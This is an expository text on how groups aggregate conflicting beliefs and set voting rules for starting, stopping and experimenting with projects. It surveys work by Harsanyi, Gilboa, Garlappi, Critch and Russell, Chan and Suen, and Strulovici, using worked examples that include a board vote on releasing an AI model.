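A group could instead combine its members' beliefs, combine their aims separately, and choose the best decision given both. In 1955 John Harsanyi showed that this is compatible with the Pareto principle, which requires the group to respect unanimous preferences, when everyone agrees on the probabilities. Under those conditions, the value the group puts on each outcome must be a weighted sum of its members' values for that outcome.

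This breaks down when beliefs differ as well. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser showed in 1979, and Mongin in 1995, that a group generally cannot do all of the following:

- rank its options by expected value, using one set of probabilities and one set of values, as each member does
- respect every unanimous preference
- avoid taking its probabilities or its values from a single member.

Even copying one member's beliefs and values fails to satisfy a stronger version of the Pareto principle, which also covers cases where some members are indifferent. In the duel, the conflict arises when society averages the two men's beliefs. Each man then has a 50% chance of winning and the duel is worth −2 to each, so society would reject a duel that both men want. Society could endorse the duel by adopting one man's beliefs and values, but ignoring the other's would not really respect unanimity.

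Gilboa and colleagues respond by weakening the Pareto principle so that the group has to respect unanimity only when its members agree on the probability of every outcome of the options they are comparing. The duel does not meet this condition. They prove that the restricted principle holds exactly when the group's probabilities are a weighted average of its members' probabilities and its values are a weighted sum of theirs. The two sets of weights can differ, so a group may trust one member's forecasts more than another's and still count everyone's interests equally. The theorem does not determine the weights, and guaranteeing that none of them is negative requires further conditions.

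Averaging can give a badly wrong probability if members have private information. In the urn example, both people first say 10%, so the average is 10%, even though their two estimates together show that the number is even. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises the same problem for the restricted principle, since members may agree on a probability only because each knows something different. A committee can avoid this by sharing its evidence first, but members with the same evidence can still reach the same probability through incompatible reasoning.

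### A release vote with two premises

A two-member board must decide whether to release a new AI model. The default is to withhold it, and both members must agree to a release. The losses are the same as for the board of five, so both members want a release if the probability of harm is below the 8% break-even. Harm will occur only if the model is dangerous and its safeguards fail. The members have read the same evidence, and both think these two conditions are independent.

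| | Model is dangerous | Safeguards fail | Serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | 5% | 90% | 4.5% |
| Second member | 90% | 5% | 4.5% |
| Average | 47.5% | 47.5% | 4.5% |

Both members vote for release, which satisfies the unanimity rule, even though one thinks the safeguards are nearly useless and the other thinks the model is almost certainly dangerous.

If the board averages the members' conclusions, it gets a 4.5% probability of harm and should release the model. If it averages each premise and then multiplies the averages, it gets 47.5% × 47.5%, or about 22.6%. That is nearly three times the break-even probability, so it should withhold the model.

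Averaging the premises amounts to assuming that a member who is right about one question is no more likely to be right about the other. There are then four equally likely cases:

| Who is right about the model | Who is right about the safeguards | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| First member | First member | 4.5% |
| Second member | Second member | 4.5% |
| First member | Second member | 0.25% |
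| Second member | First member | 81% |

The average is 22.6%, and nearly all of it comes from the last case, in which both of the pessimistic estimates are right.

Averaging the conclusions leaves out the last two cases. It assumes that one member is right about everything and that the board doesn't know which. On that assumption, learning that the model was dangerous would give the board strong evidence that the second member was right. The board would then lower its probability that the safeguards fail from 47.5% to 9.5%, even though both members think the two questions are unrelated.

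The members agree that harm has a probability of 4.5% and that the premises are independent. Averaging their conclusions preserves the 4.5% but gives up independence, while averaging their premises preserves independence but changes the probability of harm. Other kinds of average do not solve this problem. The log-odds average, for example, gives about 41% for each premise and 17% for harm.

Whether the board should average the members' conclusions or their premises depends on why they disagree. The second member's two estimates may both come from one outlook, such as a belief that advanced models are usually dangerous but easy to contain. If that outlook is right, she is probably right about both premises, so averaging the conclusions makes sense. If she judged each premise separately, on separate evidence, averaging the premises makes more sense. If each member is an expert on one of the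 questions, the board may want to use each expert's estimate for their own question instead of averaging. It should then put the probability of harm at 81% if the first member is the expert on safeguards and the second on models, and at 0.25% if their expertise is reversed.

A board that cannot tell which description fits can give each some weight. With a chance w that the members' judgements on the two premises are separate, and 1 − w that one member is right about both, the probability of harm is

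4.5% × (1 − w) + 22.6% × w.

This exceeds 8% once w is above about 19%, so the board should withhold the model unless it is fairly confident that one member is right about everything.

This vote is not a problem under the restricted principle. Both members put the probability of harm at 4.5%, so the principle applies, and a weighted average of their beliefs also gives 4.5%. The principle would no longer apply if the members also cared about other outcomes, such as ending up with a dangerous model whose safeguards hold, which the first member considers 0.5% likely and the second 85.5% likely. Whether the members count as agreeing depends on how finely the board describes the outcomes.

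### Stricter tests of agreement

Economists have proposed other ways to separate sound agreement from spurious agreement, mostly with financial trading in mind. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a test with two conditions. Everyone the change affects must prefer it given their actual beliefs, and there must also be some single belief under which they would all prefer it.

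Two of their examples show the difference between agreement that depends on conflicting beliefs and agreement that doesn't. Ann bets Bill a dollar that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year. She puts the probability at 2/3 and he puts it at 1/3. Ann expects to gain only if the probability is above one half and Bill only if it is below, so no shared belief could make both of them want the bet. In the other example, Agnes and Barry are considering a start-up that would make $10 million if it succeeds and lose $1 million if it fails. Agnes puts the chance of success at 90% but won't risk her own money. Barry puts it at 30% and offers to invest the $1 million in return for half the profit. He expects to gain if the chance of success is above one in six, and Agnes expects to gain at any chance above zero. Their deal passes because both would still want it if they agreed on any chance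 above one in six.

A regulator could apply this test without knowing anyone's beliefs, since it needs only the payoffs in each possible state of the world. But a bet passes if any single belief would make it attractive to everyone, even a belief that nobody holds. Gilboa and colleagues give the example of two investors who each put money into a joint project. One is certain that the first of three states will occur, and the other is certain of the second. The project passes because it would pay both of them well in the third state, which both consider impossible. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that adding a wildly improbable state in which everyone does well could make almost any bet pass.

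Brunnermeier and colleagues judge an agreement using only beliefs that lie between those of the members. They start from a bet between two economists, Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson, about whether a pillow was filled with natural down. Joe was 90% sure that it was, and Bob thought the chance was only 10%. The loser would pay the winner $100, but they had to cut the pillow open to find out, and the winner would spend $50 on a new one. Each expected to gain $35. Under any shared belief, the $100 only passes from one to the other, and together they lose the $50 spent on the new pillow.

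Under this *belief-neutral* criterion, one option is better than another if its total value is at least as high under every mixture of the members' beliefs and higher under at least one. Not making the bet is therefore better than making it. A bet can fail the no-betting test, but that test cannot rank the default above an option that everyone prefers.

| | No-betting test | Belief-neutral criterion |
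|---|---|---|
| Duel | Fails | No duel is better |
| Start-up | Passes | The deal is better |
| Model release | Passes | Depends on how the board mixes beliefs |

The release passes the no-betting test because both members would want it under either member's belief. The test rules out only agreement that depends on people wanting different things, so any unanimous decision by members with identical aims also passes.

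Under the belief-neutral criterion, the board again has to choose between averaging premises and averaging conclusions. If it mixes the members' complete views, the probability of harm is 4.5% under every mixture, and releasing the model is better. If it mixes their probabilities one premise at a time, the probability of harm is above 8% unless one member has more than about 95% of the weight, and neither option is better under every mixture. Brunnermeier and colleagues define beliefs as probabilities for each successive step and then mix those. Taken literally, this suggests the second method, but they did not design the criterion with a case like this in mind.

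The criterion often cannot rank the options. In another version of the pillow story, Bob is 90% sure that the filling is poisonous, and removing a poisonous pillow would be worth $100 to society. Cutting it open is then worthwhile on Bob's belief but wasteful on Joe's. In such cases Brunnermeier and colleagues advise the planner not to intervene. On the five-member board, where estimates of harm run from 2% to 40%, the criterion cannot rank a pause against leaving the system on either. It would favour a pause only if every estimate were at least 8% and at least one were higher. When board members share the same aims and have only one probability to estimate, the criterion therefore works much like a unanimity rule, and the advice not to intervene also protects the default.

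The criterion also assumes that the planner knows some of the beliefs are distorted, which justifies setting aside people's stated preferences. This assumption is easier to defend for overconfident traders than for careful members who started from different priors.

### Unanimous support for a voting rule

Members can agree on a voting threshold for incompatible reasons. Nakada, Nitzan and Ui (2025), in *Robust Voting under Uncertainty*, imagine a group choosing a rule for deciding on an amendment. Some members support the amendment and the rest oppose it, and each side believes that more than two-thirds of the group agree with it. All of them support a two-thirds rule because each side expects to win under it, but at least one side must be wrong. If the group turns out to be evenly divided, the amendment fails and only its opponents get the result they expected. If its supporters then complain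 that the rule favours the other side, pointing to the original unanimous vote is a weak answer.

Nakada and colleagues propose judging a rule by a set of possible forecasts of how members will vote, without deciding which forecast is right. A rule is *robust* if, under every forecast in the set, at least one member gets the outcome they voted for more than half the time. If a rule is not robust, there is a forecast in the set under which every member would do at least as well with a rule that always gave the opposite result.

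Under a supermajority rule, every member can get their way less often than under the opposite rule, which would pass exactly the proposals that the supermajority rule rejects. Suppose a group of nine needs six votes to make a change. If each proposal has exactly five supporters, and every member is equally likely to be among them, every proposal fails. Each member then gets their way four times in nine on average, compared with five times in nine under the opposite rule. The two-thirds rule is robust if the set of forecasts excludes cases like this one. If the set includes every possible forecast, the robust rules are those that give each member's vote a fixed weight, which can be zero, and let the side with more weight win, with weights that make ties impossible. Simple majority with an odd number of members is the only such rule that treats all members equally.

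This defence of simple majority does not depend on members agreeing about the future. But like Rae's earlier argument, it does not account for how bad a wrong decision would be. A dictatorship is also robust, since the dictator always gets their way.

### Members who reserve judgement

So far each member has had one exact probability. A more cautious member might consider a range of probabilities plausible, endorse an option only if it is at least as good as the alternative for every probability in that range, and otherwise reserve judgement. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, examine the principle that a group should not judge one option to be at least as good as another if no member does.

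The principle can also give weight to spurious agreement. Two politicians with opposite ideologies, Ann and Bob, compare a reform with the status quo, which is worth 0 to both. In one state of the world, the reform is worth 30 to Ann and −70 to Bob, and in the other these values are swapped. Both think the probability of the first state could be anything from 20% to 80%. At 80%, Ann expects to gain 10 from the reform, so she cannot say that the status quo is at least as good. Bob cannot say so either, because he expects to gain 10 if the probability is 20%. Since neither can say so, the principle implies that the group cannot either, even though the reform leaves them worse off by a total of 40 in both states.

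Ann and Bob accept the same range of probabilities but rely on opposite ends of it. Kurata and Nakamura prove that when members' aims differ enough, a group can follow the principle only if it counts just one member's aims or if every member whose aims it counts holds the same single probability.

The problem disappears if the principle applies only when members want the same outcomes. Suppose the reform is worth 30 to both politicians in the first state and −70 to both in the second, so it is worthwhile only if the first state is at least 70% likely. Ann's range is now 60% to 80% and Bob's is 20% to 30%. Neither can endorse the reform, so the group should not endorse it. The group therefore cannot adopt Ann's highest figure, 80%, as its only belief, although an earlier averaging rule would have allowed this. Kurata and Nakamura show that for every way of choosing one plausible belief from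 each member, the group's range must include some weighted average of those beliefs. If the chosen beliefs are 60% for Ann and 30% for Bob, the group's range must include some probability from 30% to 60%, and the reform is not worthwhile at any of these probabilities.

Abstentions that leave a default in place do not always mean that the board judged it the better option. Suppose every member thinks the probability of harm from a new model could be anywhere from 4% to 12%, and that releasing it is better than withholding it only if the probability is below 8%. None of them can endorse either option, so they might all abstain, and the default would take effect.

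## Starting and stopping a project when members disagree about its prospects

A vote to begin a project changes the default. Before the vote, nothing happens unless enough members agree to begin. Afterwards, the project continues unless enough members agree to end it. If both decisions require unanimity, the most pessimistic member can prevent the project from starting, but once it has started, the most optimistic member can keep it going.

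A member may vote against a project she considers worthwhile because she expects to be unable to get out if it goes badly. Garlappi, Giammarino and Lazrak (2019), in *Belief Polarization and Investment*, modelled a group of investors in this position who have the same aims and information but forecast different rates of growth in the project's income.

### Two investors and one exit

Suppose two investors, a pessimist and an optimist, can buy a project now or not at all. They share its cost and income equally, and both must agree to buy it. They can sell it at any later time for a fixed sum, but again only if both agree. The figures below are for one investor's half.

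Income currently arrives at a rate of x a year and goes up and down at random. The investors agree on its volatility, σ, but not on its average growth rate, μ. They discount future money at an interest rate r, and a sale would pay each of them D. If they sell when income first falls to some level X, an investor who expects growth of μ values the project at

x/(r − μ) + (X/x)ᵐ × [D − X/(r − μ)].

The first term is what the project would be worth if they kept it forever, and the rest is the value of being able to leave. An investor who sells receives D and gives up income that is by then worth X/(r − μ) to her. The factor (X/x)ᵐ is the present value of one dollar that she will receive when income first reaches X. It is less than a dollar because that may take many years or never happen. The exponent depends on her forecast:

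m = [μ − σ²/2 + √((μ − σ²/2)² + 2σ²r)]/σ².

It is higher for the optimist, who considers a large fall in income less likely. Each investor's best exit level is

X* = D(r − μ) × m/(m + 1).

If income were D(r − μ), keeping the project forever would be worth as much as selling it. Both investors would wait to sell until income was well below that level, because it might recover, and they could still sell later if it didn't.

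In the main example, the interest rate is 5% and the volatility is 30%. The pessimist expects growth of 1% a year, which makes m 0.73, and the optimist expects 3%, which makes m 0.90. D is 1, which can stand for $1 million. Suppose each half currently earns $30,000 a year, so x is 0.03. The pessimist wants to sell when annual income falls to $16,900, while the optimist would wait until it falls to $9,500.

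Since a sale needs both votes, the optimist decides when it happens. If the pessimist proposes selling when income is $16,900, the optimist can refuse, knowing that he will still want to sell at $9,500. He might threaten to block a later sale in return, but she has no reason to believe him because blocking it would hurt him too. At an income of $12,000, he thinks the project is worth $0.94 million and she thinks it is worth $1.03 million. He would rather sell for $1 million, but the project continues because she won't agree.

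The prospect of a late exit lowers the project's value to the pessimist from the beginning. In millions of dollars, he works it out as follows:

| | Sale at his level, $16,900 | Sale at her level, $9,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Value if they never sold | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| Gain from selling at that level | 0.576 | 0.763 |
| Present value of one dollar at the sale | 0.657 | 0.429 |
| Value of being able to leave | 0.379 | 0.327 |
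| Total value of the project | 1.129 | 1.077 |

If each half costs $1.10 million, the pessimist expects to gain $29,000 when he controls the exit and to lose $23,000 when the optimist does, so he votes against buying. The optimist expects to gain $586,000 with her own exit level. The pair therefore turns down a project that either member would accept with control of the exit.

This happens at any cost between $1.077 million and $1.129 million. Below that range both vote to buy, and above it the pessimist would refuse even if he controlled the exit. The range is only about 5% of the project's value to him, but it widens as the forecasts move apart. If the optimist expected growth of 3.9%, she would hold on until income fell to $5,500, and the project would be worth just under $1 million to the pessimist. He would then block it at any cost from $1 million to $1.129 million. A cost below $1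 million is ruled out because the investors could resell at once for a profit. A project can therefore fail to start because one member has become more optimistic, which makes it harder for the other to leave.

### Larger groups and other rules

Suppose a larger group has n members, numbered from the most pessimistic to the most optimistic, and needs q votes either to start or to stop. Member n − q + 1 is pivotal for starting and member q is pivotal for stopping, and these two are the ends of the gridlock interval. They are the same person only under simple majority in an odd-sized group, and a higher threshold moves them further apart.

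Garlappi and colleagues give an example with four members, who expect growth of 1%, 1.5%, 4% and 4.9%. Adding a fifth member who expects 2.5% shows how the rules compare in an odd-sized group. The last column gives the cost per share, in millions, at which the group rejects a project that each of the five would accept if they controlled the exit.

| Rule for both votes | Forecast that decides the start | Forecast that decides the exit | Costs at which the group rejects it |
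|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 2.5% | 2.5% | None |
| 3 of 5, with a veto for the most pessimistic member | 1% | 2.5% | 1.10 to 1.13 |
| 3 of 5, with a veto for the most optimistic member | 2.5% | 4.9% | None |
| 4 of 5 | 1.5% | 4% | 1.07 to 1.13 |
| 5 of 5 | 1% | 4.9% | 1.00 to 1.13 |

The problem arises over the widest range of costs under unanimity. A supermajority rule creates it in a group that would avoid it under simple majority, and a single member's veto can do the same. The optimist's veto does no harm in this example because the member who expects 2.5% would accept the project at any of these costs, however late the group exits. With other forecasts, the optimist's veto can also lead the group to reject projects.

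Under unanimity, any difference in forecasts leads the group to reject some projects that every member would accept alone. Under a four-of-five rule, small differences don't cause this. If the member who decides the exit expects 4% growth, the group rejects such a project only when the member who decides the start expects less than about 1.75%. Garlappi and colleagues also found that a large enough difference can cause these rejections at any level of volatility. Higher volatility makes them less likely when the project's current income is low and more likely when that income is high.

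The problem arises because the second vote is on whether to reverse the first. Buying exchanges a known sum for an uncertain income, and selling does the opposite, so the members most reluctant to buy are the most eager to sell. If the second vote were instead on whether to expand the project, the pessimists would be the reluctant ones both times, and the same member would be pivotal in both votes.

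Simple majority in an odd-sized group is an easy solution only if the group has just one chance to buy. In *Group-Managed Real Options*, the published version of this work, Garlappi, Giammarino and Lazrak (2022) consider groups that must choose when to invest as well as when to leave. They found that such a group's decisions no longer match those of its median member. The group invests later than a single decision-maker would, and it rejects projects that most of its members would accept alone. Both results hold for groups of any size and under a wide range of voting rules, and both problems get worse as differences in belief grow. Adding a seat to prevent ties may therefore do little to help a board that can postpone its decision.

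### Separate rules for starting and stopping

The two investors could avoid the problem by giving the pessimist control of the exit. In the example, he would then expect to gain $29,000, and she would expect to gain $491,000, which is less than she would expect with her own exit level. Both would prefer this to rejecting the project, which gains them nothing. If they reject it under the original rule, they are in a *deadlock*, because they keep a default that both think is worse than an available alternative.

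The pessimist doesn't need full control to change his vote. The table shows the project's value to each investor, in millions, at four exit levels:

| What sets the exit | Income at which they sell | Value to the pessimist | Value to the optimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pessimist's forecast, 1% | $16,900 | 1.129 | 1.591 |
| The average forecast, 2% | $13,400 | 1.118 | 1.659 |
| A fixed compromise | $11,300 | 1.100 | 1.681 |
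| The optimist's forecast, 3% | $9,500 | 1.077 | 1.686 |

If the project costs $1.10 million, a promise to sell at $11,300 is just enough to win the pessimist's vote, and making it costs the optimist less than $6,000 of expected value. The promise has to be binding, because when income reaches $11,300 the optimist will still want to keep the project, and she will refuse to sell if a sale needs her vote. Garlappi and colleagues note in an earlier draft that if the investors voted on the exit level just once, at the outset, they could settle on any level between their two preferred ones. When they vote as events unfold, only the optimist's level can result.

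A group that can't fix an exit level in advance can use a different threshold for stopping a project than for starting it. If starting takes q of n votes, stopping should take n − q + 1, the size of the smallest blocking group. The project then continues only while at least q members support it, and the same member is pivotal in both votes. A board of five that needs four votes to start a project would need two to stop it, and one that needs all five would let any member stop it.

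An easier exit has disadvantages when the group would have started the project anyway. If each half cost $1.05 million, both investors would buy under the original rule. By their own forecasts, the pessimist would then gain $52,000 from being given control of the exit, and the optimist would lose $95,000. An easy exit also brings back the unilateralist's curse if any one member can end a good project by mistake. The harm from such a mistake depends on what is lost by stopping and whether the group can start again. A board that recalls an AI model can usually release it again later, whereas a sale is final.

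### Assumptions behind the result

Garlappi and colleagues support these results with proofs and calculated examples, without testing them on the records of real boards. Several assumptions matter for how far the results apply:

- *No learning.* Members keep their original growth forecasts however the project's income develops. Groups that learn as they go may behave differently.
- *No side payments.* At a cost of $1.10 million, the optimist could pay the pessimist $23,000 to cover his expected loss and still expect to gain $563,000. Business partners can often make such a deal, but members of a public board normally can't buy one another's votes.
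- *An agreed value after exit.* Everyone knows what a sale would bring. If members disagreed about that too, the pessimist might no longer be the one most willing to leave.
- *Known beliefs.* Each member knows the others' forecasts and can work out when they will agree to stop. A pessimist who underestimated the optimist's confidence might vote for the project and regret it.

The investors might also negotiate over the exit when the time comes. Garlappi and colleagues model the uncertain outcome by giving the optimist some probability of getting her way. At a cost of $1.10 million, the pessimist votes for the project if he thinks that probability is below about 56%. With negotiation, the investors therefore reject fewer projects, but they still reject some unless the pessimist is sure to win.

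### Why averaging beliefs can make a group inconsistent

A group could avoid the conflict between two pivotal members by appointing a manager to decide for it. In the same model, a manager who used an average of the members' growth forecasts would never reject a project that each member would accept alone. The pessimist might still object to some of her decisions. For example, if each half cost $1.12 million, she would buy the project, although his half would be worth only $1.118 million to him given the exit level she would choose.

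The manager's decisions are consistent because she uses a single forecast throughout. Averaging works less well if the group calculates a new average whenever it learns something. Garlappi, Giammarino and Lazrak (2017), in *Ambiguity and the corporation*, studied groups that do this while keeping the weight on each member's probabilities fixed. They found that such a group is typically *dynamically inconsistent*, meaning that it chooses the best plan for each possible piece of news but wants to do something else when the news arrives.

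For example, two partners can buy a drilling licence for $46 million. A survey will then show whether the rock is sandstone or limestone. After the survey they can sell the licence for $50 million, or drill, which brings in $100 million if there is oil and nothing if there isn't. They share everything equally, and the group gives their beliefs equal weight.

| | First partner | Second partner | Average |
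|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the rock is sandstone | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Chance of oil if it is sandstone | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Chance of oil if it is limestone | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Overall chance of oil | 44% | 44% | 44% |

Before the survey, both partners put the chance of oil at 44%, so drilling whatever the result would be worth $44 million to each of them, compared with $50 million from selling. The group's best plan is to buy the licence and sell it after the survey. But whichever rock the survey finds, one partner then puts the chance of oil at 40% and the other at 80%. The average is 60%, so the group drills. Nobody with a single consistent belief could expect a survey to raise their probability from 44% to 60% regardless of its result.

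If the partners foresee this, they will not buy the licence, because they would be paying $46 million for something both value at $44 million. They reject it even though both believe that buying and then selling it would make a profit of $4 million. Garlappi and colleagues found the same kind of failure in their model, where a group turns down an investment that all its members consider worthwhile, because some of them expect to disagree with the group's later decisions.

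This happens because the survey's result gives more influence over the decision to the partner who thought that result less likely. Suppose the survey finds sandstone. Beforehand, the second partner's optimism about sandstone hardly affected the group's plans, because he thought sandstone unlikely. Afterwards, his 80% estimate counts as much as his colleague's 40%.

Trading can sometimes solve the problem. If members can buy one another's shares, the one who values the project most will take it over and invest. Members can also sell outside investors a security that changes what the members receive in different circumstances, so the members no longer disagree about later decisions. However, Garlappi and colleagues found that trading sometimes leads to too much investment instead of too little.

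A group can also stay consistent by averaging its members' beliefs once, at the start, and treating the result as one person's belief. Finding sandstone then counts as evidence about which partner is right. The first partner thought sandstone was nine times as likely as the second did, so her weight rises from 50% to 90%. The group now puts the probability of oil at 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 80%, or 44%, and sells the licence as planned.

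### Giving more weight to whoever predicted better

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, showed that a group may need to shift its weights in this way even when its members have different aims. They consider an agent, such as a company or a robot, that acts for several people. Its policy is efficient if no other policy would be better for one of them without being worse for another, where each judges by their own beliefs. With two people, they proved that an efficient policy always chooses the action that maximises

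w₁P₁V₁ + w₂P₂V₂.

Here w₁ and w₂ are weights set at the start. P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities each person originally assigned to the agent's observations so far, given its actions. V₁ and V₂ are how well each person expects to do from the action and what follows it. The person who assigned the observations a higher probability therefore gains weight relative to the other. If both people have the same beliefs, P₁ and P₂ are always equal, so the relative weights stay fixed and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's weighted sum.

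In Critch and Russell's example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about its colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the colour, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this second policy.

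No robot that adds up their values with fixed weights can follow that policy. If one person's weight is more than twice the other's, the robot gives that person the whole cake whatever its colour, and otherwise it always splits the cake. But if the weights start equal and shift according to each person's predictions, a red cake makes Alice's weight nine times Bob's, and she gets all of it.

Alice and Bob's agreement on this policy is an example of spurious unanimity, because the policy is efficient only under their own conflicting beliefs. Under any belief they could share, winner-takes-all produces a total value of 30, while splitting the cake produces 40. Winner-takes-all would also fail the no-betting test, because Alice gains from it only if red is more than two-thirds likely and Bob only if red is less than one-third likely.

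Weights that shift are easier to defend when people have the same aims, as the drilling partners do. Nobody gains at a colleague's expense, and the shift affects only whose forecast guides the next decision. Even then, as with the two premises of the release vote, the shift is justified only if being right about one question makes someone more likely to be right about the other. For example, a partner who correctly predicted the rock may still be wrong about where oil is found.

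Critch and Russell assume that people know one another's beliefs and have already revised their own as much as they want to. They also point out that such an agreement lasts only if people still honour it after their predictions have failed. A member who has lost weight in the group's decisions may have little reason to honour it, especially if she thinks she was just unlucky.

She may well be right, because it can take a long time to tell from results whose forecast is better. Suppose the optimist and the pessimist in the investment example begin with equal weights, and income falls from $30,000 to $10,000 a year over five years. This fall supports the pessimist only weakly. With volatility of 30%, it is only a little less likely under her growth forecast of 3% than under his of 1%, so the weights move to about 55% for him and 45% for her.

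## Learning, waiting and the fear of later vetoes

Members of many groups change their forecasts as evidence comes in, unlike the investors in the last section. They have to decide how much evidence is enough, which depends on what they expect their colleagues to do once it arrives.

### When to stop gathering evidence

*Deliberating Collective Decisions* (Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues, 2018) models a committee that chooses between two options while evidence comes in. At each moment, members vote for one of the options or for more deliberation. The committee adopts an option as soon as enough members vote for it, and keeps deliberating until then. Both options need the same number of votes, so neither is the default.

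Stricter thresholds lead to longer deliberation and more accurate decisions in this model. *Does Majority Rule Produce Hasty Decisions?* (Chan and Suen, 2012), an earlier paper that became part of it, shows how. Each member votes for the first option once its probability of being right is high enough, votes for the second once that probability is low enough, and waits in between.

Suppose three members must choose between technical standards A and B, and public tests gradually show which is better. Two members are patient. If they had to choose at once, the first would pick A when its chance of being better was above 43%, and the second only when it was above 57%. The third is impatient and will soon settle for whichever standard is ahead.

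With the discount rate and speed of learning from Chan and Suen's numerical example, the first member, deciding alone, would adopt A when its probability rose to 73% and B when it fell to 17%. The second would adopt A at 83% and B at 27%. If the group starts from even odds, the voting rule has these effects:

| Rule | Group adopts B when A's probability falls to | Group adopts A when its probability rises to | Right choice | Average time, unanimity = 100 |
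|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 29% | 71% | 71% | 36 |
| Unanimity | 18% | 82% | 82% | 100 |

Under simple majority, each patient member needs only the impatient one's vote, so the member keener on A decides when to adopt A and the member keener on B decides when to adopt B. Under unanimity, the more reluctant member decides each time. Both patient members prefer unanimity here if A's probability starts between 44% and 56%.

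The stopping points also affect one another, because each member's willingness to stop early gives the other a reason to stop earlier. Under simple majority, the second member knows that her colleagues will adopt A at 71%, although she would rather wait until 83%. Waiting is worth less to her because it might end in a premature choice of A, so she votes for B at 29% instead of 27%. The first member has the same worry about B and votes for A at 71% instead of 73%.

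Under unanimity, the first member expects the group to adopt A later than she would like. This also makes waiting less attractive, so she votes for B slightly sooner than she would if she were deciding alone. Members respond to a late decision by stopping earlier themselves, which tends to limit long deliberation, while haste can build up.

If the third member is impatient enough, simple majority has another equilibrium, in which the group decides without deliberating. She will vote for B after the slightest evidence in its favour, so the first member votes for A before any can appear. If A and B are equally likely to be right at the start, the group adopts A immediately and is right only half the time. Chan and Suen prove that one extremely impatient member is enough to make such an equilibrium possible under simple majority in a group of any size.

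For a collapse, both sides must be able to win with the impatient members' help. If n is odd and an option needs q votes, this can't happen with up to 2q − n − 1 very impatient members. Very patient members create the opposite risk, endless deliberation, which the others can avoid if they can reach the threshold without them. A group can therefore have up to n − q very patient members. For a group of nine, the limits are:

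| Votes needed | Very impatient members it can have without a collapse | Very patient members it can have without endless deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 of 9 | 2 | 3 |
| 7 of 9 | 4 | 2 |
| 8 of 9 | 6 | 1 |
| 9 of 9 | 8 | 0 |

A moderate supermajority gives some protection against both problems, but Chan and Suen do not claim that it is always better. If members differ only in which option they favour, or only in how patient they are, most of them prefer simple majority. Impatience can also represent low stakes, since a member who cares little about the outcome may mainly want the meetings to end.

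The model can include members with different priors, as long as they agree on how strongly each new piece of evidence favours A or B. A member who starts with a lower probability for A then behaves like one who prefers B, and needs more evidence before she votes for A.

*Individual and Collective Information Acquisition* found that laboratory groups made especially hasty and inaccurate decisions under majority rule. Groups did better when they could decide after each piece of evidence whether to collect more, instead of fixing the amount in advance, and the benefit was largest under unanimity. But accuracy takes time, and unanimity can make members wait too long for it. Chan and colleagues show that every member of a balanced committee would rather let a moderate chair decide when to stop than require unanimity.

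### Trying an option that may hurt some members

Sometimes a group can learn what a change will do only by trying it. Strulovici (2010), in *Learning While Voting*, studied groups that can try an uncertain option and return to a safe one if they don't like the results. He found that members have less reason to experiment when they share control than when one of them can make every decision.

Sharing control exposes each member to two risks. She may turn out to lose from the change while enough others gain to keep it in place, which Strulovici calls the *loser trap*. Or she may turn out to gain while the others vote to go back, which he calls *winner frustration*.

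In one of his examples, a community that divides its earnings equally considers letting members keep what they earn. Suppose it has five members, who each receive $160 a day under the old system. Under the new one, talented members would earn $224 a day and the others nothing. Each member has an independent 50% chance of being talented, and a trial of negligible length would show who is.

A member who could choose for the whole group after the trial would keep the new system if she were talented and otherwise go back. She would expect to earn $192 a day, halfway between $224 and $160. When the group votes instead, the two risks reduce this amount:

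| Votes needed to keep the new system | Expected loss from the loser trap | Expected loss from winner frustration | Expected daily income if the group holds the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | $75 | $0 | $117 |
| 2 of 5 | $55 | $2 | $135 |
| 3 of 5 | $25 | $10 | $157 |
| 4 of 5 | $5 | $22 | $165 |
| 5 of 5 | $0 | $30 | $162 |

Everyone earns $160 without a trial, so under simple majority the members vote against holding one. The trial would cost them nothing, but each member fears what the others will do with the results. Requiring four votes makes the trial worthwhile.

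Requiring all five votes to keep the new system removes the loser trap, since any member can restore the old one. But the new system then survives only if all five are talented, which happens one time in 32. When exactly four are talented, the group goes back to the old system even though the new one would raise its total income from $800 to $896. If going back required unanimity instead, a single talented member could keep the new system in place, as in the first row. Strulovici proves that for any two thresholds, each does better than the other in some cases.

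One general advantage of requiring unanimity for the risky option is that members will always try it if its expected payoff is already higher than the safe option's. Under simple majority, they may refuse to try it even then if early news about one member could change how the others vote.

When learning takes time, a group also gives up sooner than a single decision-maker would. In one of Strulovici's examples, a winner earns ten times the safe income, so the new option's expected income equals the safe income when the chance of being a winner is 10%. A person deciding alone would continue past that point in the hope of success, until the chance fell to 1%. Under simple majority, when the known winners are one short of a majority, the remaining members would, by his formula, stop at 2.5% in a group of 17 and at about 8% in a group of 101. In very large groups, they see almost no value in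 learning because each has so little control over how the group uses the information.

One member's success encourages the others to continue with the change, even if it reveals nothing about their own chances. They hope to become winners too, and with more winners the group is less likely to drop the change before they can benefit. This effect ends when the winners gain a majority, because the others can then no longer return the group to the default.

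A threshold that rises over time can solve the problem. If the change is worth keeping, the number of winners should grow, so the group can require more votes for it as time passes. Strulovici shows that a suitable schedule of thresholds produces the highest possible total income, but the members must fix the schedule at the outset. If they choose each threshold later, whoever is in control at the time will choose one that suits them.

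*Collective Experimentation*, by Freer, Martinelli and Wang, reaches a different recommendation in a model with two rounds of news. The best rule in theory requires unanimity to abandon a trial midway, so that members who have yet to succeed cannot end it early. But in their laboratory tests, simple majority did better than this rule, apparently because it is more robust to players' mistakes.

Groups can also experiment for too long. If news comes as accidents instead of successes, members who have not yet been hurt may continue too long because they ignore the losses of those who have. The risks of experimenting too little and too long both disappear if the option is certain to be either good for everyone or bad for everyone and the members interpret the results in the same way.

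### Waiting to learn whom a project will benefit

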